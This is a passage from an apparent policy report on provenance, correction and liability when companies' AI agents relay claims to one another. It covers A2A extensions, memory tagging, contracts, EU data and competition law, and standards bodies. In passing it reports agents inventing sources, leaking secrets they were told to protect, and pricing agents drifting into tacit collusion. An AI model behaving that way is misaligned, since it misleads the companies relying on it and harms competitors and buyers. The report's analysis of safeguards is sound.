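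Copying is an advantage when agents pass on facts. The supplier's agent could put the freight agent's sentence in one field and its own comments in another. But copying preserves false claims as reliably as true ones, and the agents in Cao and Dou's study had no new evidence to correct them. The study also didn't test whether readers treat a claim with more caution when they see that it is unsupported. They may not, since only one of the four models that Metales and colleagues tested consistently used a note about a shared source.

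### Eon's provenance extension

Eon uses a similar record in a working product. Its assistant might report that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week. To check that figure, a colleague needs to know which tasks it includes and how recent the data is. In the account for the Agentic AI Foundation, Eon's engineer calls the lack of this information the biggest gap the team found in A2A.

Eon's extension adds a set of data called DataContext to the metadata of each reply:

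- the query that the agent ran
- the definitions it used
- the data sources, with the age of each
- a confidence level with caveats
- flags about the governance of the data

The query is the most useful part because a colleague with access to the same data can run it again, but the manufacturer doesn't have that access to the freight company's systems. The nearest equivalent would be a saved copy of the port's notice, which the purchasing agent could compare with the current one. Companies would also do better to attach the record to the finished quote than to a message, since an A2A server doesn't have to keep every message.

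### No test of the whole chain

There is little evidence on how well such records work over a complete task. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and classified 25 benchmark entries. None of the 25 covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its effects and any repair. Benchmarks for answers based on retrieved documents label the evidence but leave out tools and memory. Security benchmarks include tools and attacks but don't label the evidence for each claim. None of the 25 scores whether a system can use its records to undo the damage from an error.

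The survey started from 15 works and followed their citations, so it may have missed benchmarks. It also dates from June 2026, before the experiment by Cao and Dou. That experiment covered one part of the chain, the relaying of text, but did not include tools, memory or attackers.

The survey also found that the published descriptions of the tracing systems it compared don't mention any protection against later changes to their logs. A company debugging its own agents can accept this, but in a dispute the manufacturer would have to trust logs that the supplier could have edited. A2A-CaseVerify and *NovaFabric* (2026), both from September, add such protection.

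### Tags that follow the data

A record attached to a message can disappear when an agent saves the message's content in its memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, reports that agents attribute facts to the wrong party, or invent an authority for them, when their memory is plain text without sources. Weeks later, the supplier's agent might wrongly recall that the port authority had confirmed the closure to it directly.

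An origin tag is an identifier that software copies from a claim to everything derived from it. It spreads in the same way as an information-flow label, but it identifies where the data came from, not who may read it. Two reports with the same tag also count as one source. *MemLineage* (2026) stores this information with every entry in an agent's memory. Each entry includes its writer, a hash of the original data, a trust level, the earlier entries it came from, the time and a signature. For the supplier's agent, part of the memory could look like this:

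| Entry | Writer | Derived from | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The port is closed until 10 March | Freight agent | Outside message | External |
| B. Use air freight for orders due before 10 March | Supplier's agent | A | Derived, untrusted |
| C. Quote the manufacturer $13.80 a valve | Supplier's agent | B and the price list | Derived, untrusted |

Software can follow these links back from the quote to the freight agent, and forward from the false claim to every entry that depends on it.

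It is hard to determine which earlier entries an output depends on. If software tags an output with everything in the model's context, tags accumulate just as labels do. If the model lists the entries it used, it may leave one out. Wang and colleagues consider such self-reports the weakest kind of provenance data. *MemLineage* also stores a weight for each earlier entry so that software can distinguish strong links from weak ones, but this distinction is only as reliable as the weights.

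### Recalling a false claim

Tags could also help a correction reach companies that the sender of a false claim has never heard of. Suppose the freight company discovers on 28 February that its agent used the old notice. It had reported the closure to 40 suppliers, each with one affected customer.

1. The freight company signs a correction that contains the identifier of the false claim and sends it to the 40 suppliers.
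2. Each supplier's software finds the memory entries and quotes derived from the claim, and marks them as invalid.
3. It sends the correction to every customer that received one of those quotes.
4. The customers' software does the same. Everyone returns a signed receipt to whoever sent them the correction.

The freight company never needs to know who the customers are. Each company only has to keep a list of what it sent to whom. The receipts matter because, as Alshammari and Bahsi point out, a log entry or a successful transmission doesn't prove that the recipient received a message.

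The correction stops at any company that fails to pass it on. If 90% of companies pass it on, it reaches 36 of the 40 customers. In a chain with four companies between the source and the last customer, it would reach that customer in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

Attackers could also abuse recalls. A company that sells air freight might send a false correction to suppress the news that the port has reopened. So software should withdraw a claim automatically only when the company that signed it asks. But a dishonest source won't withdraw its own lie, so others, such as the port authority, need a way to dispute it. A dispute could prompt recipients to recheck the claim without deleting it.

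Corrections clearly helped in Yu and colleagues' simulation, but there is much less evidence that tags can deliver them. *Always-On Agents* found that systems mostly keep provenance as a log for accountability and rarely use it to carry a deletion through to later entries. Provenance records are especially likely to be lost when an agent condenses many memories into one, which is when they would be most useful. *NovaFabric* can list everything a record affected during an agent's work, but the list ends at the trust boundary unless other companies keep compatible records.

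A recall also can't undo every consequence. If the manufacturer can cancel air freight within a day, a correction on 28 February would still save the $28,000. After the plane has left, a correction can only prevent further orders based on the same claim.

### Signed falsehoods and invented sources

A valid signature does not show that a claim is true. If the freight company invents a closure to sell air cargo, its signature will still be valid and every hash will match. Wang and colleagues stress that a record's correctness is independent of its protection against changes, so even a fully protected record can contain a false link between a claim and its evidence.

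The signature at least prevents the freight company from denying that it made the claim. A draft submitted to the IETF notes that existing protocols provide no proof of what the other party asserted. It proposes a signed message for A2A with a stated purpose and an expiry date. An expiry date would also help against honest errors. If reports about ports expired after 24 hours, the supplier's agent would have had to request a new one instead of using one that was a week old.

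An agent can also leave out its source. The supplier's agent could discard the freight company's part of the record and report the closure as its own signed observation. The hashes would still match because the chain would start with the supplier. No cryptographic check can find a source that the sender never mentioned. But the supplier would then be responsible for the claim itself, and a buyer could demand evidence for it as for any other observation.

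Invented sources are easier to catch. A language model may cite a notice that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support its claim, so ordinary software should write the record of sources from the pages the agent opened and save a hash of each page. A dishonest operator could still change this software. If the port authority signed its notices, the freight company couldn't invent one, but it could still attach an old one.

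### Paraphrased claims

If software traces claims by matching their text, rewording a claim breaks the link to its source. "The port is closed until 10 March" and "No ships can dock before 10 March" have completely different hashes, although the second may be a paraphrase of the first. A search for shared words might also miss the connection. Tracing is harder still when an agent combines several claims. For example, "Air freight is the only way to keep the factory running" depends on both the port's status and the factory's stock.

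The simplest way to keep a claim traceable is to store the original sentence and its identifier next to any paraphrase. When a claim combines several others, the record should list all of them.

If a claim's identifier is already missing, a model can look for the source by comparing meanings, as in the experiment by Cao and Dou. This might show that two sentences match, but not that one came from the other. Wang and colleagues describe tracing evidence through paraphrases, summaries and memory as an open problem. An operator should mark any link that a model has inferred, so that nobody later treats it as a recorded fact.

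### What a record reveals

A complete record can expose the business relationships behind a claim. The manufacturer would learn which freight company the supplier uses and could go to it directly. If the freight company received the records of later quotes, it would learn who the supplier's customers are. Wang and colleagues warn that such records, including the attached evidence, may also contain confidential documents, passwords and personal data.

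Companies can hide a name by replacing it with its hash. Slides from the 126th meeting of the IETF describe a similar method for records of conversations. It replaces a hidden prompt with its hash and keeps the hashes of the input and output, so an auditor can still check that the input led to the output.

But a plain hash doesn't hide a name well. If the supplier could have used any of 200 freight companies, the manufacturer can hash all 200 names and see which one matches. To prevent this, the supplier has to add a long random number to the name before hashing it and reveal that number only to people who may know the name. Selective disclosure, as in the proof of a bank balance, can also show that the source is a licensed freight company without naming it.

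The more details a record hides, the less the recipient can check. Wang and colleagues see this as a direct conflict between privacy and protection against tampering. They suggest that it may be enough to protect the record's structure (its steps, links and order) without disclosing its contents. The recipient could then detect a deleted step, but the structure can itself disclose information. For example, the manufacturer may infer from three relays within a minute that its supplier relies on a broker.

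For an ordinary order, the supplier could send a short record and keep the full one. The manufacturer would learn that the report of the closure was second-hand and came from a notice of 20 February, and would receive a hash of the full record. It could then check the port's website without knowing which freight company was involved. In a dispute, the supplier would give the full record to an arbitrator, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. If the supplier had lost the record or refused to produce it, the manufacturer would have only the hash and couldn't recover the freight company's name from it.

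## Who sets the rules, and who answers when an exchange goes wrong?

An operator can set some rules for an exchange on its own, but others require shared infrastructure, a common standard, an agreement with its trading partners or action by a state. For example, an arbitrator can demand the supplier's full record only if a contract or a law provides for it.

### What each level can do

| Level | What it can do in the valve order | Where its reach ends |
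|---|---|---|
| Operator | The manufacturer can keep its maximum price away from its agent and require a person's approval for large orders | It can't inspect or correct the supplier's agent |
| Agreement between operators | The companies can define "deadline", limit the use of data and decide who pays for a false claim | It doesn't bind the freight company unless that company signs too |
| Shared infrastructure | A marketplace can check identities, reject incomplete messages and delay a purchase | It covers only the marketplace's members |
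| Standards bodies | They can publish a common format for claims and their sources | Nobody has to adopt it |
| State | It can impose duties on companies that never agreed to them, and its courts can award damages | It usually acts after the harm, and only within its jurisdiction |

Reid and colleagues divide the federated tier's shared rules between the second and third levels. They compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because both follow a common framework.

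One of their examples shows how the levels work together. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer could have prevented this by making its software check the limit again before the purchase. The marketplace could have required both agents to confirm the terms in a structured message, or given the buyer a cooling-off period.

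In the valve order, such a confirmation could read "air freight, $13.80 a valve, because the port is closed until 10 March". A purchasing manager would then see the claim behind the price. During a cooling-off period, however, the airline might sell the cargo space.

Companies have little experience with agreements of this kind. Reid and colleagues describe agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people currently negotiate for the suppliers.

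### Duties that no existing body can carry out

Some tasks are beyond every level as it stands. Reid and colleagues identify several:

- **Issuing and withdrawing identities.** The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. For websites, Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem with free, automated certificates. Withdrawing a credential is harder, because nobody knows everyone who might rely on it.
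- **Connecting vendors' identity systems.** Agents built with tools from Microsoft, Amazon and Google can share an identity system only if the vendors' versions are compatible, and no institution is clearly responsible for making them so.
- **Stopping a failure that crosses platforms.** A marketplace can suspend the freight agent for its own members, but not elsewhere. It is also unclear what would protect a company from legal claims if it halted other companies' business.
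- **Collecting minor failures.** Public databases record harm mostly after it has become news. Companies discover many subtler failures internally and have reputational reasons not to report them.

Sometimes there is also no one to hold responsible. Many companies may each act reasonably but together cause harm, with no single company making the decisive contribution.

### Terms for the valve order

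A contract can close some of these gaps for the companies that sign it. The terms below are a draft for the manufacturer and the supplier, and the time limits are only suggestions.

| Subject | Draft term | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | The supplier may use the manufacturer's data to fill this order, but not to estimate how much the manufacturer would pay | The supplier raises its price after learning the shutdown date |
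| Retention | Each company deletes the other's data from its agents' memory within 30 days of delivery | An agent recalls the shutdown date in a later negotiation |
| Onward sharing | The supplier may give the freight company the address, the size of the shipment and the delivery date, and nothing else | The freight company learns how urgent the order is |
| Training | Neither company may use the other's data to train a model or write shared lessons without written consent | A secret ends up in a model or skill file that others use |
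| Logs | Each company keeps signed records of its messages and the sources of its claims for two years | Nobody can connect the records on either side of the trust boundary |
| Joint testing | The companies test their agents together before the first order and after any major change | The agents interpret "deadline" differently |
| Incidents | A company reports a leak, a hijacked agent or an unauthorised commitment within 24 hours of discovering it | The other company keeps sending data to a hijacked agent |
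| Corrections | A company corrects a false claim within four hours of discovering it and passes on corrections it receives | The manufacturer pays for air freight after the port has reopened |
| Disputes | An arbitrator may see the full records, and agreed definitions decide what a message meant | Each company insists that its own agent acted correctly |

The terms on data retention and logging conflict because the logs contain the data that the agents must delete. The companies could keep the logs in a sealed archive that people can open for a dispute but agents can't search.

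The freight company made the false claim but isn't a party to this contract. The supplier should therefore have to obtain the same promises from any company it consults, and answer to the manufacturer if that company breaks them. European data protection law already works this way for subcontractors that process personal data.

A penalty can discourage deliberate falsehoods only if it is large enough. If a company gains g from a false claim and its partner detects the falsehood with probability q, the penalty P has to satisfy

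q × P > g.

Suppose the freight company would earn an extra $8,000 from air cargo and expects a one-in-four chance of discovery. The penalty would have to exceed $32,000 to deter it, which is more than the manufacturer's loss. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce penalties far out of proportion to the harm. Better logs that raise the chance of discovery to one in two would lower the necessary penalty to $16,000, so they may work better than a harsher clause.

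### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. That includes the purchasing manager's name and phone number, but normally not the number of valves.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes, not to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes, and to keep it no longer than necessary. Responsibility depends on the company's role. A controller decides why and how to process the data, while a processor handles it on the controller's behalf under a contract that Article 28 requires. If a developer runs a supplier's agent as a processor but uses the conversations for its own purpose, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that use.

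Two other articles resemble the draft terms. Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases personal data must inform every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Neither applies to a false claim about a port, so the companies need their own terms for that.

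Whether data counts as personal can depend on the facts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that whether a trained model contains personal data has to be assessed case by case. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a dispute between two EU bodies, that data in which codes replace names isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient that can't identify the people. A freight company that receives only a code for the purchasing manager might therefore have fewer duties than the supplier, which can look up the name.

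Guidance on agents has so far applied the existing rules. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law may protect the shutdown date and the maximum price, but only if the manufacturer has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires this, and also requires that the information be secret and have commercial value because it is secret. US federal law has a similar test.

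The law doesn't specify whether telling an agent to keep a secret counts as a reasonable step to protect it. A company could argue that it gives employees similar instructions, but researchers have repeatedly found that agents disclose things they were told to protect, which weakens the argument. A manufacturer is in a much stronger position if it keeps the maximum price it will pay in separate software and has a confidentiality agreement with the supplier.

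A supplier could also infer the shutdown date from two harmless answers and argue that it did nothing wrong, because the directive permits independent discovery. The draft term on permitted purposes would forbid using the date, however the supplier obtained it.

Receiving a secret can also create liability. Under the directive, a company may not use a trade secret if it knew, or should have known, that someone had disclosed the secret unlawfully. When the supplier's agent named the competitor and its order of 6,000 valves, the manufacturer gained useful information that it could be liable for using. Its software should flag such a message for a person and keep it out of the agent's memory.

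### Prices and plans of competitors

That message also raises a question of competition law, because the manufacturer learned a rival's purchasing plans from their common supplier. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an exchange of sensitive information can be unlawful even when it passes through a supplier or an algorithm, and a company can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices.

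A single accidental disclosure by a supplier's sales agent probably isn't an unlawful arrangement. The risk grows if the agent regularly tells each customer what the others are ordering and the customers use that information to coordinate. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and courts normally weigh the effects of an information exchange instead of prohibiting it outright.

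The Court of Justice's *Eturas* judgment of 2016 is the closest precedent for messages between agents. The operator of a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message about limiting discounts to 3%. The court held that sending the message didn't by itself prove the agencies had read it. But a company that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the arrangement unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it. Lawyers can still argue whether a company "knows" of a message only its agent has read.

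Recent US cases concern pricing software, not conversations between agents. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that hotels hadn't restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software, which didn't share confidential information among them. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and could train its models on that data only once it was at least 12 months old. The settlement isn't a general rule, but companies that pool data through federated learning could use the 12-month limit as a model.

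Existing law has the most trouble with agents that never communicate. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which each seller's agent learns that rivals match every price cut, and prices settle above the competitive level without an agreement. This parallel behaviour is generally lawful if each company decides independently. A marketplace can still prohibit it in its terms, monitor prices and suspend the agents involved.

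### Who answers for an agent's statements?

Software can form a binding contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The UN's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the actions to the person who uses the system. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

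A Canadian tribunal and California's legislature have also rejected attempts to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it.

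It is less clear whose knowledge counts when an agent makes a mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program always produced the same output from the same input. This approach may not work for language models, which are less predictable and whose developers may know nothing about the subject of the exchange.

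In the valve order, the manufacturer's best claim is probably against the supplier. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a company whose false statement led the other side to sign a contract owes damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The supplier would say it trusted its freight company. The manufacturer would reply that the supplier's agent never asked for the date of the notice.

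A claim against the freight company is harder, because the manufacturer has no contract with it. US courts often allow claims over careless false information only from people the source meant to inform, or knew the recipient would inform. The freight agent answered the supplier's question and may have had no information about the manufacturer. The more times agents relay information, the weaker the last recipient's case against the original source is likely to be. This is a strong reason to make each company contractually responsible for the information it passes on.

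### How the standards bodies divide the work

A contract is easier to carry out if the agents share a format for records and corrections. Four bodies are central to this standards work, but Flanagan (2026) also lists ISO, the OpenID Foundation and others in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*.

| Body | Main role as of late 2026 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Hosts A2A, MCP and the Agent Skills format | Governs only its own projects |
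| IETF | Develops internet standards for identity and authorisation, and is considering agent context, discovery and auditing | Can't direct A2A or MCP |
| W3C | Maintains standards for provenance, decentralised identifiers and signed credentials | Doesn't run a service that issues agent identities |
| NIST | Publishes guidance, including its work on agent identity | Can't compel private companies to follow it |

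The Agentic AI Foundation has gained the widest role in setting the rules. Its *Projects* list includes A2A, MCP and the format for skill files, so members of one organisation can influence how agents exchange task data, claims and lessons.

The IETF's role is less settled. In March 2026 it held a session to coordinate its work with that of W3C, the Linux Foundation and the mobile network body 3GPP, as described in Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. In July, participants in Vienna discussed forming a working group on managing the context of an interaction across several agents. According to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), 154 people supported forming the group with the proposed charter and 51 opposed it. But 124 thought the initial scope was wrong, while 38 thought it was right. There were 137 people willing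 to write or review drafts and 42 willing to implement the protocols. The non-binding poll suggests more interest in writing a standard than in using one. One participant asked why the A2A and MCP communities would rebuild their systems on an IETF standard.

The proposal left identity and authorisation to existing groups. Naveed Ihsanullah objected that those groups deal with credentials that expire, whereas an audit is useful only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent. Another participant asked whether the framework would designate an owner for legal liability. These questions matter in a dispute that begins months after the valves arrive. In November, IETF participants held a separate session in San Francisco on a draft charter for auditing. The agenda included the difference between logging and auditing.

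Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* reports that Ihsanullah also drafted a solution for the domain company Identity Digital, which would link each agent to a responsible party even after the agent's keys or the domain's owner change. Verisign, another domain company, has proposed a way to find agents through the internet's address system. Both companies make money from domain names, so they have an interest in agents needing domain names. No IETF working group on finding agents had formed by September.

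Flanagan finds less duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. One IETF group, for example, is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may train on their content, but deliberately leaves enforcement and the authentication of web crawlers to others. A similar signal could express the draft contract's term on training, but it would still depend on the recipient to comply.

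### Binding rules or voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can change quickly, which matters while the technology is unsettled. At the Vienna meeting, a participant noted that the next version of MCP would remove the protocol's own sessions. A law requiring those sessions would already need amending. Companies can also try several formats before settling on one.

But voluntary rules are weakest against the companies most likely to cause trouble, such as a freight company that profits from false closures. The comparison with aviation also supports binding rules, since countries implement the common framework through their own laws and regulators, and airlines can't opt out of air traffic control.

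States are better placed than standards bodies to decide who answers for a claim, which serious incidents companies must report and whether a company can be sued for sharing incident data. Standards bodies are the better choice for designing the record or the signature. A law can require a company to show where a claim came from without prescribing a data format.

Shared testing could save small operators work. Suppose a small supplier has 40 large customers, each of which demands a joint test whenever the supplier changes its agent's model. With four changes a year, the supplier would have to run 160 tests, but only four if all the customers accepted a shared test. However, the body running the shared test would gain influence and could design it around its largest members' systems.

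The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presents neutral governance as a safeguard, arguing that A2A's backers, which include direct competitors, will support it together only if none of them controls it. This argument holds against dominance by one company, but large companies can still have common interests that small ones don't share. InfoQ (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Bloomberg among the foundation's top-tier members. David Nalley, a director at Amazon Web Services, chaired its governing board in February 2026. He reported in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that 97 companies had joined in the lower tiers.

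Control over how agents find one another may matter more than control over their messages. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, points out that whoever controls discovery can influence which services are easy to find, or can be found at all. People at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote a new specification for discovery, called Agentic Resource Discovery. A small valve maker could follow every rule on confidentiality and evidence and still get no orders because buyers' agents never see it.

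Binding rules can help small companies with contracts too. Under Article 13 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, an unfair term about data access, data use or liability doesn't bind a company if another company imposed it unilaterally. A marketplace that made small suppliers accept unlimited use of their data, while excluding all liability for its own false claims, might not be able to enforce those terms. But a supplier would have to be willing to challenge a marketplace it depends on for sales.
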